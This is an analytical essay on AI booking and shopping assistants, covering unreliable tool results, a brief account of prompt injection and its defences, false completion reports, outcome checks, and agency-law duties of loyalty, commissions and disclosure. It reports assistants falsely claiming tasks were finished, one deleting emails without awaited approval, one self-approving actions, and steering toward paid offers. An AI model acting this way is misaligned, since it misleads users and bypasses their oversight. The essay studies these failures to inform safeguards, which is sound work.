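In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let 14 models search the web, read summaries by another AI system or run code, and secretly altered the answers that came back. When the false answer was plausible, the models repeated it in 68.0% of cases for web search, 40.1% for the other AI system and 35.5% for code. Ignorance only partly explains this, because on questions the models had answered correctly without any tool, a false search result still replaced the right answer 56.4% of the time. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet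 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 accepted false search results about half the time.

Some models doubted the result in their written reasoning, and even stated the correct answer, then gave the user the false one without a warning. A human agent would have trouble defending that behavior. Providers can reduce the problem by instructing models to verify results, which helped with all three tools and caused little loss of accuracy when the results were true. This precaution is more limited for bookings, because a model may remember who led Germany but has to check another source to find out whether a hotel is holding a room.

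Asking the same service again may not correct an error. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026), data analysis tools returned wrong results without an error message, and the assistants' success on 118 tasks fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. Trying again helped if the tool had erred only once, but if the tool repeated the error, the assistants sometimes kept the wrong answer even after checking it.

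A result can also contain instructions. In prompt injection, someone hides commands in outside content, such as a web page or a tool's reply, so that a model will follow them. A travel agent would ignore a hotel brochure that asked for a client's bank details, because the hotel is not the client. A language model receives the user's request and the hotel's text in much the same form and can confuse the two. In law, the assistant's provider has a duty to obey the user and no duty to obey the hotel.

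Since a model may be fooled anyway, the stronger defences limit what it can do when that happens. Fu and Fu mention two systems, CaMeL and FIDES, that control how untrusted content can influence an assistant's actions. South and colleagues similarly argue for machine-enforced permissions. For example, a hotel's message cannot trick an assistant into sending the user's bank records if the assistant has no access to them.

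### Reports of success that are false

An assistant can also misreport work when its tools have returned nothing false. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a travel booking in which the assistant clicked a button, did not capture the page that followed, and said it could see the reservation details. It added two flights to the user's calendar and reported that the booking was complete, although nobody had verified the confirmation. The calendar entries made this worse because they would have looked to the user like independent proof.

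*HINTBench* (2026) includes a category for errors like this, such as reporting an order as submitted when it is still a draft. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), false claims of completion made up 75.8% of failures on a set of everyday app tasks, among systems that explicitly signal when they have finished. The study also found that AI judges took confident closing language as a sign of success, so a provider that has a second model read the first one's report may repeat the mistake.

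Checking the actual record works much better than relying on the assistant's own report that a task is finished. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) compared the two methods. When the service was working normally, relying on the report produced false completions in 21 of 56 trials (38%), while checking the state of the system at the time of the report produced one. When the service had a fault, relying on the report produced false completions in 37 of 56 trials, and checking the system produced none.

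*Experience Rot* (2026) found a similar gap among assistants that used a tool in an outdated way they had learned earlier. The assistant succeeded in 94 of the 97 runs in which it read the record back after writing it, but in only 1 of the 184 in which it did not. The assistants chose whether to read the record back, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, but a gap this large is hard to explain otherwise. The failures were also very hard for the user to notice, since 347 of 348 failed runs in tests with complete documentation ended with a message reporting success.

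### Supervising a longer chain

For a single hotel room, checking the outcome is usually enough. A two-week tour with ten bookings needs checks along the way, because a failed ferry on the second day can make the next eight hotel bookings useless. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish outcome monitoring from process monitoring, which follows the work in progress and takes more resources. They recommend process monitoring for long or critical tasks.

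A service is harder to supervise when it delegates part of the work. If a travel company's AI system passes a hotel request to a wholesaler, the assistant has no contract with the wholesaler and may not know its name. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the travel company check the wholesaler's work and send the assistant a signed report. The assistant would then supervise the travel company's checking, perhaps relying on a third party's certification that the company checks properly. A signature proves who made the report but not that the room exists, so the assistant should still contact the hotel when it can.

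They also suggest fixed points in a long chain where a company must either accept responsibility for everything further down or stop and get new authority from the user. That would at least prevent a task from passing through five companies that each assume another is watching.

### Stopping in time

Supervision is only useful if the assistant can act on what it finds. Tomašev and colleagues would let a system retry a failed step automatically if it can undo the effects, and otherwise have it stop or call in a person. They also want explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action. An assistant can easily undo a room booking with free cancellation, but it should ask the user before making a non-refundable payment to an unfamiliar company.

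An assistant may act without approval even when told to wait for it. Genasci Smith and colleagues recount that in February 2026 a security researcher at Meta told an OpenClaw assistant to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval, but it deleted emails from the inbox instead. A provider can enforce the wait outside the model by withholding permission to pay until the user confirms. It should require confirmation only for important steps, because people who face constant requests start approving them unread, a problem South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue".

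Stopping a task that has already been passed to other companies means cancelling the permissions they hold. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic cut-offs that cancel every credential in the chain when one participant behaves suspiciously. Credentials with short expiry times are a useful backup because they lapse even if the cancellation message never arrives.

### Which check would have caught the missing room

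A useful check has to look for more than a record. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) defines success as a condition on the state of the world after an action. For an invoice, the record must exist, carry the right number and show the right amount. For the hotel request, the condition could be:

success = (the hotel holds a reservation) AND (guest and dates match) AND (total price ≤ $900)

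Every part of the condition must be true. A reservation for the wrong week fails, and so does an otherwise correct one at $1,400. The source of the information matters as much as the condition, as the failed booking shows.

| Check | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Does the reply have the right format? | Passes, because it contains a plausible confirmation number |
| Is the charge within the limit? | Passes, at $840 |
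| Did the service have valid permission? | Passes, if its credential covered the booking |
| Does the booking service repeat its confirmation? | Probably passes, since it would consult the same faulty record |
| Does the hotel have the reservation? | Fails, because no room is booked |

Only the hotel could have supplied the missing fact. The assistant could have looked up the reservation on the hotel's own website or sent the hotel a message, using contact details that did not come from the booking service.

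How much that check saves depends on when it happens. If the service had to reserve the room before taking payment, a check between the two steps would have saved the user the whole $1,150. Tomašev and colleagues suggest holding payment in escrow until someone has verified the work, which has the same effect. A check just after payment might not have recovered the $840, but it could have left time to find another room at about the original price and avoid the extra $310.

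The check is also cheap enough to expect. If a service fails once in 200 bookings and each failure costs $1,150, the average loss is $5.75 per booking. A check before payment is worth making if it costs less than that, and an automated lookup should cost far less. A check after payment that saves only the $310 is worth $1.55 on average, which could still cover a lookup but perhaps not a phone call by staff.

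A hotel with no record of a booking may still receive it later, because some services pass reservations on only after a delay. *Verified Tool Calls* warns that a check can wrongly report failure when a change takes time to appear. An assistant that immediately booked a second room could leave the user paying for two. The assistant should instead set a deadline, check again, and describe the booking as unconfirmed in the meantime. If the hotel still has no record while affordable rooms remain, the assistant should stop any pending payment, cancel the service's authority to book, and find another room.

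## Loyalty when the assistant chooses where to send the task

A provider can choose a reliable booking service, give it exact instructions, confirm the room with the hotel, and still wrong its user. Suppose the user gets the $840 room they asked for and the stay goes well, but the booking service pays the provider $84, a tenth of the price, for sending the customer. Whether the provider may keep that money depends on its duty of loyalty to the user.

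Section 8.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency states an agent's general duty of loyalty, and the next two sections cover particular conflicts. Under section 8.02, an agent may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business. If the provider is an agent, that rule covers the $84. Section 8.03 forbids an agent to be the other party to the principal's transaction or to act for that party. A provider would break this rule by supplying one of its own rooms, or by selling rooms for a hotel chain while supposedly shopping for the user.

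The principal can consent to any of this under section 8.06, but only if the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly, and discloses every material fact that it knows or should know would affect the principal's judgment. A statement in the terms of service that the company "may receive compensation from partners" would probably not be enough, because it omits who pays, how much, and whether the payment affects the choice of service.

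The benefit need not be money. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a shopping assistant whose operator gathers competitive intelligence from its users' purchases. They compare it to a lawyer who uses what a client has revealed to trade shares, which is a breach whether or not the client is harmed.

### Why the user can claim the profit

If $840 was the best price available, the user has lost nothing and ordinary damages would be zero. Agency law can still require the agent to hand over its gain. Alt had to give up his resale profit even though de Bussche had received his minimum price for the steamer. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a simpler case. A principal sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and the agent finds them for $9,000, bills the principal for $10,000 and keeps the difference. The saving belongs to the principal, even though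 the principal was willing to pay $10,000.

English courts have applied the rule even to honest agents. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1967), a solicitor acting for a trust used what he had learned in that role to buy shares in a company and turn it around. The trust also owned shares in the company and profited from his work. The House of Lords still made him account for his own profit, though it allowed him generous payment for his skill.

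That is less harsh than it seems, because the user would otherwise have to prove damages. This would require knowing which rooms the assistant had rejected, what they cost that day, and which one a loyal assistant would have picked. The provider holds most of that evidence. The commission is easier to prove because it is a single figure in the provider's accounts.

Taking away the profit from secret commissions is a weak deterrent if users rarely discover them. If one user in a hundred finds out about an $84 commission, the provider can expect to repay an average of 84 cents per commission. The rule works much better for a regulator that can inspect the accounts, because 10,000 commissions of that size come to $840,000.

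### The $450 offer and the $425 offer

Steering can also cost the user money. In Riedl and Desai's main example, a user asks the assistant to buy an item for less than $500. The assistant finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it for $450 because the assistant's company has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn that the lower offer existed. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty.

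The assistant followed the instruction, since $450 is under $500. The purchase would also count as helpful, honest and harmless, the three criteria AI companies commonly use when training models, because the assistant completed the task, told no lie and did nothing dangerous. Riedl and Desai therefore argue that developers need to build loyalty into those criteria. Research on whether a model follows its user's wishes tends to consider only the user and the model, not the company that deploys the model and can profit from its choices.

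An assistant can pay more and still be loyal if the user benefits from the extra expense. The same paper describes an agent with up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. A courier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75, but the post has been unreliable lately. Choosing the courier is reasonable because the extra $20 buys a better chance of on-time delivery, whereas the extra $25 in the other example buys the user nothing.

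A little algebra shows when a payment changes the choice. Let *v* be what an offer is worth to the user after paying its price, *c* the payment the provider would receive from the seller, and *w* the weight that the selection process gives to the provider's income. The assistant then picks the offer with the highest value of

*v* + *w* × *c*

A loyal assistant has *w* = 0. For any other assistant, the user's loss from steering is at most *w* times the difference between the payment on the chosen offer and the payment on the offer best for the user. If the $450 seller pays $45 and the $425 seller pays nothing, the assistant picks the more expensive offer once *w* exceeds 25/45, or about 0.56. If both sellers pay the same amount, it picks the cheaper offer whatever the weight. Most of the problem in choosing between sellers therefore comes from unequal payments, although even equal payments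 give the provider a reason to prefer a purchase to no purchase.

### Bias and payment

An assistant might also choose the $450 offer when nobody is paying for the choice. Models respond to flattering tool descriptions and to the order of a list, and shopping experiments have found similar biases. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah et al., 2025) describes a mock online shop in which each product's position, price, rating, reviews and labels were randomly varied. All the models favoured the top row but differed in which column they preferred. They were less likely to choose products tagged "sponsored" and more likely to choose products the platform had endorsed.

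The result for sponsored tags is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that models can discount an advertisement they recognise. But a provider's own deals can influence the model without such a tag, through its standing instructions, the list of services it is allowed to see, or its training. Models' preference for endorsed products is also a concern when the platform granting the endorsement earns more from those products.

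In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market released in 2025, AI assistants bought from AI systems representing businesses. The assistants strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. No commission was involved, so a provider whose assistant behaves this way has a problem with its duty of care rather than its duty of loyalty.

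A model's bias toward certain services becomes a problem of loyalty once the assistant's provider makes money from it. If a company discovers that its model prefers whichever service is listed first, and then sells the first place, its users end up with the service that paid, even though the model has not changed. Telling paid bias from unpaid bias requires running the same requests with and without the payment, and examining the provider's contracts as well as the model's choices.

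### How the choice earns money

Providers can earn money from routing by charging a fee on each sale, selling advertising, or sending users to their own products. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it announced that merchants would pay a small fee on completed orders and that the fee would not influence product results. But when ranking merchants that sold the same product, it would consider whether a merchant had enabled the checkout feature, along with price, quality and availability. A merchant that declined to join, and so paid no fee, could rank lower for an identical product. This may benefit users who value a quick checkout, but it also benefits OpenAI.

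In January 2026, OpenAI said it would test advertising in ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid versions in the United States and keep the advertisements separate from answers. The following month, Anthropic said its assistant, Claude, would carry no advertising. A promise that advertisers cannot influence answers is close to a promise that *w* = 0, but outsiders can't confirm it just by reading the answers.

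Amazon has a different kind of interest. Its "Buy for Me" feature, introduced in April 2025, buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app, and in May 2026 Amazon made it part of Alexa for Shopping. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that Amazon gains by keeping shoppers in its app and collecting data on what they buy from competitors. They add that Amazon doesn't tell users how the assistant weighs its own products against others, or whether profit margins and advertising relationships affect its recommendations. They describe an incentive to steer users, which isn't evidence that Amazon does so.

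### What stockbrokers owe

Stockbrokers have faced this conflict for decades, since they choose where to send each customer's order and some destinations pay for it. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, requires them under its rule *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning* to use reasonable diligence to find the best market. The resulting price must be "as favorable as possible under prevailing market conditions". Whether a broker has been diligent depends partly on the number of markets checked and the size and type of the trade.

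A broker's duty of best execution rests partly on an agent's duty of loyalty, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-15* (2026), a consultation on updating the guidance. Payment for order flow, the money a trading firm pays a broker for sending it customers' orders, may not interfere with the duty. A broker may not count such payments when comparing the quality of markets.

Under the guidance, a broker that doesn't review every order must compare results at least once a quarter, for each security and type of order, and must include markets it doesn't currently use. Orders that the broker fills from its own stock have so far needed individual review, because the conflict of interest is greater. A broker that sends all its orders to another firm breaks the rule if it never independently reviews that firm's results. A broker also may not insert an unnecessary middleman between the customer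 and the best market.

Most of this would also apply to an assistant. For city hotels and beach resorts separately, a provider could compare the booking services it uses with ones it doesn't, ignoring what each one pays the provider. It would check its own travel products booking by booking. If it passed every hotel request to one travel company's AI system, it would still have to find out whether users were getting good rooms at good prices.

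The comparison with brokers is weaker on price. One share in a company is the same as another, and US brokers can measure their results against a published national best price. Two hotel rooms at $840 may differ in location, noise and cancellation terms, so the "best" room depends on what the user asked for. A provider could defend almost any single booking by pointing to such differences. It would have more trouble explaining why, over 10,000 bookings, users who cared only about price kept getting the more expensive of two identical rooms from the service that paid the provider more.

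### Does the payment cause the harm?

The dispute over payment for order flow provides some evidence. Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025), in *The "Actual Retail Price" of Equity Trades*, placed 85,000 simultaneous orders through six accounts at five brokers. The average cost of buying and then selling ranged from 0.07% to 0.46%, or $7 to $46 on $10,000 of shares, excluding commissions. The gap arose because trading firms gave different brokers different prices for the same trades. Differences in payment for order flow did not explain it.

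The study shows that customers can do badly for reasons other than payment. With only five brokers, though, it could easily miss a modest effect of payment, so it doesn't show that payments are harmless. *Who Is Minding the Store?* (Huang, Jorion and colleagues, 2024) found one reason unrelated to payment in 150,000 randomised trades. Some trading firms were persistently more expensive than others for the same broker, yet most brokers hardly changed where they sent orders. In a simulation, routing orders based on past performance cut trading costs by 34%. When a new trading firm entered the market, the existing ones lowered customers' costs by 14%.

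For assistants, this suggests that removing commissions would solve only part of the problem. A provider that never compares its booking services can cost users money even if it earns nothing from the choice. Payment can also distort decisions that these studies of trading costs did not cover, such as whether the customer buys a share or a riskier product on which the broker earns more. Similarly, an assistant whose provider earns more on package tours could suggest one to someone who only wanted a room.

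A 2024 amendment to the European Union's financial markets rules bans investment firms from accepting payment from third parties for routing client orders. Germany used a transitional exemption, so the ban took full effect there only on 1 July 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin outlines key dos and don'ts for neobrokers after the PFOF ban* (2026). Customers can't opt out of the ban, which applies even when they tell the broker which venue to use, according to PayTechLaw's *The PFOF ban comes into force*.

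The same article describes a way around the ban, in which a trading venue owned by the broker's corporate group charges unusually high fees and its profit flows back to the broker as a distribution. A&O Shearman's *PFOF is gone, the conflict of interest isn't* says that such structures had circulated in the market for some time before the German regulator described them. The European Commission has responded with a broad reading of the ban, and its answer in ESMA's *Payment for order flow (PFOF) prohibition and OTC execution of client orders* (2026) extends it to orders executed outside formal trading venues. An assistant's provider facing a ban on hotel commissions could try something similar by buying a booking company.

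### When an intermediary owes no loyalty

Taking a commission doesn't prove that someone owed loyalty. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court decided three appeals about car dealers who had arranged finance for their customers and received commission from the lenders. The customers, who knew little or nothing about the commission, argued that the payments were bribes or secret profits, and the Court of Appeal had agreed.

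The Supreme Court reversed that part of the decision. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), a fiduciary duty arises when someone undertakes to manage another person's affairs and should realise that the other expects loyalty. The dealers had given no such undertaking. They were openly trying to sell cars, and arranging the finance was part of making the sale. They had no authority to commit the customer to a loan, and even an offer to find the best deal was not an offer to act selflessly.

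A retailer's own assistant seems much like the car dealer. Someone who asks it for a kettle can hardly expect it to set aside the retailer's interests. The same applies to a hotel chain's booking assistant.

An independent assistant has nothing of its own to sell, the user hands it the decision and often the means to pay, and its provider may well advertise it as working for the user. Those facts point towards an undertaking of loyalty. The court did say that a known or apparent financial interest in the deal counts against implying loyalty, and a provider could argue that everyone knows free software makes money somehow. But knowing that a company makes money is different from knowing that it earns $45 on one offer and nothing on the other. The court would also look closely at the contract, which the provider writes.

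If a provider is a fiduciary, the outside service may be liable too. The court refused to abolish the civil wrong of bribery, under which a person who secretly pays someone else's agent is liable for the amount of the bribe. A booking service that knew the provider was acting for the user, and secretly paid it $84, could itself owe the user $84.

One customer, Marcus Johnson, won without showing that anyone owed him a duty of loyalty. The commission was 25% of the sum he borrowed and 55% of the total charge for credit. His documents described products from "a select panel of lenders" but concealed that one lender had a right of first refusal. He hadn't read them, which counted against him, though the court doubted that a lender could expect an unsophisticated customer to read them. The court held that his relationship with the lender was unfair under the Consumer Credit Act 1974 and awarded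 him the commission with interest. The Act applies to credit, so the hotel user could not rely on it.

An assistant that steers or misleads consumers in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to break general consumer law, whatever its provider's status. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), research published in March by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, discusses the risk that an assistant is not a "faithful servant". It warns that assistants may steer people towards products that are more profitable but suit them less, and that personalisation could make the steering harder to see.

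The research illustrates this with an assistant that manages a household's shopping, subscriptions and bills. The legal risks include hidden incentives and biased recommendations, and one safeguard is to train the assistant to disclose its incentives and affiliations. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the regulator's separate guidance expects price-comparison services that use AI to disclose their market coverage, how they rank results and their links with suppliers. Fines can reach 10% of global turnover. Consumer law therefore deals well with deception and harm, but it is less clear that it would make a provider give up the $84 if the user got the best room at the best price.

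### The self-dealing rule in the AI AGENT Act

Goodman describes the American bill as a ban on platforms deploying "double agents", assistants that appear to serve the user while working for the platform. The ban is in section 3(g)(1)(B) of the June draft from Senator Mark Warner's office. An assistant may not manage a user's purchases, accounts or other online dealings in any way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". It also may not act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations.

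Software can't keep a commission, so the rule makes sense only if it covers benefits to the provider. On that reading, an assistant clearly violates the rule if it buys at $450 because of a deal when $425 was available. The $84 commission on the best available room doesn't violate the rule as worded, because the user suffered no detriment. The draft is narrower here than section 8.02 of the Restatement, which forbids the benefit whether or not it harms the user.

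The clause on reasonable expectations could close the gap, because a user may reasonably expect that an assistant "working for you" won't take secret payments from the other side. A company can't lower that expectation through terms of service that conflict with the draft's duties.

The draft is stricter than the Restatement on consent. Because users can't waive the draft's duties, a user apparently couldn't agree to pay $25 more so that the provider earns its commission. The provider might argue that the user suffers no detriment overall, because the commission pays for a free service worth more than $25. But the draft regulates each way of managing the user's affairs, which suggests that the regulator would judge the purchase on its own. Section 3(i) expressly allows providers to charge users a fee but contains nothing about charging sellers.

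Article 12 of the European model rules also deals with conflicts of interest, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). A referral fee creates such a conflict because the supplier owes duties to the consumer while taking money from the business on the other side of the purchase. Article 15 adds a duty to warn users about a trading partner the supplier knows is problematic. This would matter if the supplier kept sending users to a booking service that had failed to pay refunds, because the service paid well for referrals. At the same event, Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission cautioned that some of the rules may be too rigid and could hold back innovation.

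### A ban, consent or a duty to get the best result

The best argument for letting providers take commissions is that the commissions fund free assistants. A user who books two $840 stays a year, at a 10% commission, brings in $168, or $14 a month. Without that income, the provider might have to charge a subscription, and the users who left would include many who can least afford a human travel agent. The CMA expects capable assistants to be especially useful to vulnerable consumers, who often miss good deals because finding them takes time and confidence.

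The service isn't free, because hotels have to recover the commissions they pay and may do so by raising prices for every guest. Still, many people would accept that arrangement if they understood it, and it would be paternalistic to forbid it only because the money comes from the seller. The objection is to the commission's effect on the choice, so the rule should address that effect.

A flat ban on commissions is blunt, but it has the great advantage that an inspector can check compliance from the accounts, without working out why a model chose one hotel over another. Experience with brokers suggests, however, that some companies would move the payment inside their own group, and the ban would do nothing about a provider that doesn't bother to compare services. A ban that covered only outside commissions would also favour companies large enough to own the hotel site, the payment service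 and the assistant. To be fair, it would have to cover preference for in-house products as well, and inspectors would then again face the difficult task of working out why the assistant made its choice.

Relying on consent respects the user's wishes and fits existing agency law, but the user has to judge a conflict of interest without seeing how it affects them. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only for people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative to switch to. An assistant's user may never see the options the assistant rejected. Someone who agrees that "partners may pay us" has not agreed to lose $25 on a particular purchase, and probably wouldn't agree to that if asked.

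A duty to get the best result for the user seems the better foundation because it protects against both bribery and inertia. Commissions could remain lawful with the user's informed consent, provided the selection process ignores them. The assistant's provider could make that independence easier to believe by charging every service the same flat fee per booking. Charging every service the same percentage has nearly the same effect when offers are similarly priced, since 10% of $450 is only $2.50 more than 10% of $425, but the provider still earns more from the more expensive sale. The provider could also credit the whole commission to the user and charge openly for the assistant.

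A user's consent should not permit the assistant to choose a worse result for the user in order to benefit the provider. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a slightly looser ban on steering that "materially" undermines the user's interests. With that qualifier, providers would avoid lawsuits over a few cents, but it could also excuse steering that costs users $2 on each of a million bookings. No user would notice the loss, and the provider would gain $2 million, so a regulator should measure materiality across all the bookings together.

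A ban makes more sense where nobody can easily check the result. A user can compare two prices for the same hotel room in a minute, but it may take years to discover that a loan or an insurance policy is unsuitable. The commission on these products can also be large enough to outweigh any promise to ignore it, as it was for Johnson.

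## What the user must be told, and when

The provider in the hotel example knows, or can find out, which company has the $840, what that company pays for the business, and whether the hotel has a reservation. Its user can't see any of this. Under section 8.11 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal any facts it knows or should know, if the principal would want them or they are material to the agent's duties. The parties can agree to narrow this duty, and it doesn't cover facts the agent must keep confidential for someone else.

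Section 8.12 adds a duty to account, which requires the agent to keep records of the money and property it receives or pays out for the principal and to show them to the principal. The agent must also keep the principal's property separate from everyone else's, so a provider needs its users' agreement to pool their money with its own before paying booking services.

Section 2020 of the California Civil Code requires an agent to use ordinary diligence to keep the principal informed of the agent's acts. The Arkansas Supreme Court enforced the duty to account against an employee who ran a store with sales of about $398,000 over seven years. The employee had the burden of keeping an accurate record and had failed to do so. By the same reasoning, a gap in an assistant's record should count against the provider, not the user.

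Section 666 of the German Civil Code requires a representative to pass on necessary news as the work proceeds, report on its progress when asked, and give an account at the end. The section also applies to paid work, unlike the German presumption against transferring a mandate.

Article 1993 of the French Civil Code requires a representative to account for everything received under the mandate, even money that nobody owed the principal. Article 400 of the Swiss Code of Obligations is similar. In 2006 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court applied it to commissions that a bank had paid a client's asset manager. The manager had to disclose the commissions and hand them over unless the client had knowingly given up the right to them. A provider under a Swiss mandate would probably have to report its $84 commission too.

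### Before the booking

Before an assistant hands a booking to an outside company, the user needs to know which company it is, whom it acts for, what personal data it will receive, what it earns, and who pays if the booking fails. For example, a user who learns that the company sells rooms in its own name can expect it to look after its own profit. A user who learns that it won't refund a failed booking may prefer a room they can pay for on arrival.

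The user must also be told what data the assistant will share. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites a September report in *The Guardian* that Meta's assistant gave out a user's home address without permission, which sent a buyer to the house.

Section 8.11 doesn't require a notice for every call, and few users would want to be told that the assistant had used a calculator. But when a decision is important, a bare list of facts may be too little. The California Department of Real Estate tells real estate agents that their duties include explaining what they disclose and counselling the client about it. An assistant is well suited to this because a user can ask it what "non-refundable" means.

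In the United States, the FTC's Endorsement Guides, which were written for advertising, may already cover the provider's commission. They call for disclosure of connections that "might materially affect the weight or credibility" of an endorsement. A film star paid to praise a hotel has such a connection, and so does a provider that earns $84 when its assistant recommends the hotel. The guides interpret the general ban on deceptive practices and aren't a separate law.

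Genasci Smith and colleagues think the guides should in theory apply to assistants, but are unsure whether regulators will enforce them, especially where an assistant acts without involving the consumer. If the assistant books a room without recommending it first, there may be no endorsement, even if a commission influenced the choice. They would therefore require developers and deployers to disclose referral fees, affiliate relationships and revenue sharing that could affect an assistant's decisions. The list of duties in the June draft of the AI AGENT Act does not include this requirement.

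Under article 8(2) of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, online shoppers must explicitly acknowledge, when they place an order, that they are taking on an obligation to pay. They usually do this by pressing a button, but an assistant that orders through a protocol has no button to press. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, finds it unclear whether an assistant can give this acknowledgement for the consumer or whether a person still has to confirm.

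### Confirm, object or opt out

Article 6 of the European Law Institute's model rules (the ELI Model Rules) gives suppliers of assistants several ways to keep the consumer in control. Under a confirmation model, the assistant finds the $840 room and waits for the user to agree before booking it. Under an objection model, the assistant announces that it will book the room at, say, six o'clock unless the user objects. The supplier can also let consumers opt out entirely, which they can do once instead of for each booking.

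Under the objection model, the assistant takes a user's silence as agreement. The user may be silent because they are asleep, so the model suits only bookings they can still cancel when they wake up.

Busch suggests that the law could require a person to confirm a purchase again above a certain price or for certain kinds of product. Genasci Smith and colleagues would similarly require consent for some high-stakes actions and sensitive fields, but not for everything, because that would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. A price threshold is easy to apply but can miss risks, since paying an unknown company $100 in advance may be riskier than promising to pay a hotel $840 on arrival.

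Article 6 is about the consumer's contract, so a screen showing the hotel, dates and price would apparently satisfy it without mentioning the booking service. The provider should put the facts about the service on the same screen, since the user is about to make a decision that depends on them.

### While the work is under way

A fact can become important after the user has agreed. If the price rises from $840 to $890, still under the $900 ceiling, the assistant can probably wait until its final report to mention the change. If free cancellation is no longer available, the user now carries a risk they didn't accept, and the assistant should tell them before it pays. It should do the same if it switches to a booking service other than the one the user approved.

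Users may welcome some interruptions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during a task rather than only at the end.

The duty to warn users about a problematic trading partner, in Article 15 of the ELI Model Rules, can also apply at this stage. A careful provider would usually stop using such a business, so the warning matters most when the user picked the business or when no other company offers the room. It also matters after a booking. If the provider learns on Monday that a business has stopped paying refunds, users with rooms booked for Friday need to know.

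The European Law Institute's wording covers only what the supplier is aware of, which could reward a provider for not looking for problems. Section 8.11 of the Restatement is better because it also covers facts the agent should know. A provider with 50 complaints about one service in its own inbox would have trouble arguing that it had no reason to know of a problem. Warnings can also be wrong, and a false one could drive customers away from an honest hotel. The provider should therefore describe the facts ("12 of our last 40 bookings failed") rather than just label the business as problematic.

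### The record afterwards

A good record helps the user prove what happened. *Duties And Liabilities Of An Agent To His Principal*, part of an old treatise on contracts, states that agents must keep regular accounts and vouchers (proof of each payment) and are liable for losses caused by failing to do so. *Tex. Est. Code § 751.104* is more detailed, and requires an account from an agent under a power of attorney to describe each receipt, payment or action, list known debts, and include any other facts needed to fully understand the principal's property. The agent must also hand over the supporting documents unless the principal directs otherwise.

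For the hotel booking, a comparable record would contain the user's request, the service's offer, the data the assistant sent, the payment, the service's confirmation and the hotel's reply. It should preserve the original messages, because assistants sometimes report success when a task has failed. The user also needs a short summary and a copy to send to the booking service or a court, both in a form that non-engineers can read.

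The provider's record is especially important because other companies' records may be misleading. For example, if the assistant used its user's credentials, the booking service's log might show that the user chose the room and approved the payment.

Section 3(g)(1)(E) of the draft AI AGENT Act from Senator Mark Warner's office would require an assistant to record its actions on the user's behalf in real time and provide the records on request. This makes it harder for a provider to write a convenient account after a complaint. Users couldn't waive this duty or any of the draft's others.

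The clause has three weaknesses. Users have to ask for the records, and someone who doesn't know an outside service took part may see no reason to ask. The records cover only the assistant's actions, so they could omit the $84 commission that the booking service pays the provider. The clause also exempts records that the user has told the assistant to delete. This protects privacy, but a user who clears their history before discovering the missing room may destroy their own evidence. The provider should warn users when a deletion would affect an unfinished booking.

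The draft would have NIST identify or develop technical standards for auditable records. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that it does not require providers to adopt NIST's standard for delegation, and they propose making adoption a condition of registration. They would also require providers to report serious incidents, including unauthorised actions and financial damage, to the FTC so that it could connect complaints that look isolated to each user.

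### What assistants show their users

Michael and Roesner tried five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 to see how they handled permissions. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked the user to approve every action that came under a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to give approval in advance. They found no permission settings for the remote browser that ChatGPT controls in agent mode. In that mode, ChatGPT used Gmail without the approval that chat mode required.

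Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". Under "Needs approval", it sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user. It once created an email draft this way, and the researchers found the evidence in the browser's developer console, where few users would look. OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, had a similar automatic review, but users had to switch it on.

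Users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant, couldn't withdraw its access to a folder during the session in which they granted it.

These products change quickly, so the companies may have fixed some of these problems. But the settings that Michael and Roesner describe only control what an assistant may do. They don't show the user whom an outside service works for, what the provider earns from it, or who would refund a failed booking. A user could approve every step of the hotel booking and still lack most of the facts they needed beforehand.

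### Whether people read the prompts

Adding those facts to a prompt helps only if people read it. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software professionals and surveyed 115 about assistants such as Claude Code. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the share who read carefully may be lower than reported.

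Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that Claude Code's users approve 93% of its requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users approve them without reading. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to change or delete something or to gain wider access. People seem to save their attention for requests that look dangerous, which is sensible if the prompt makes the danger visible.

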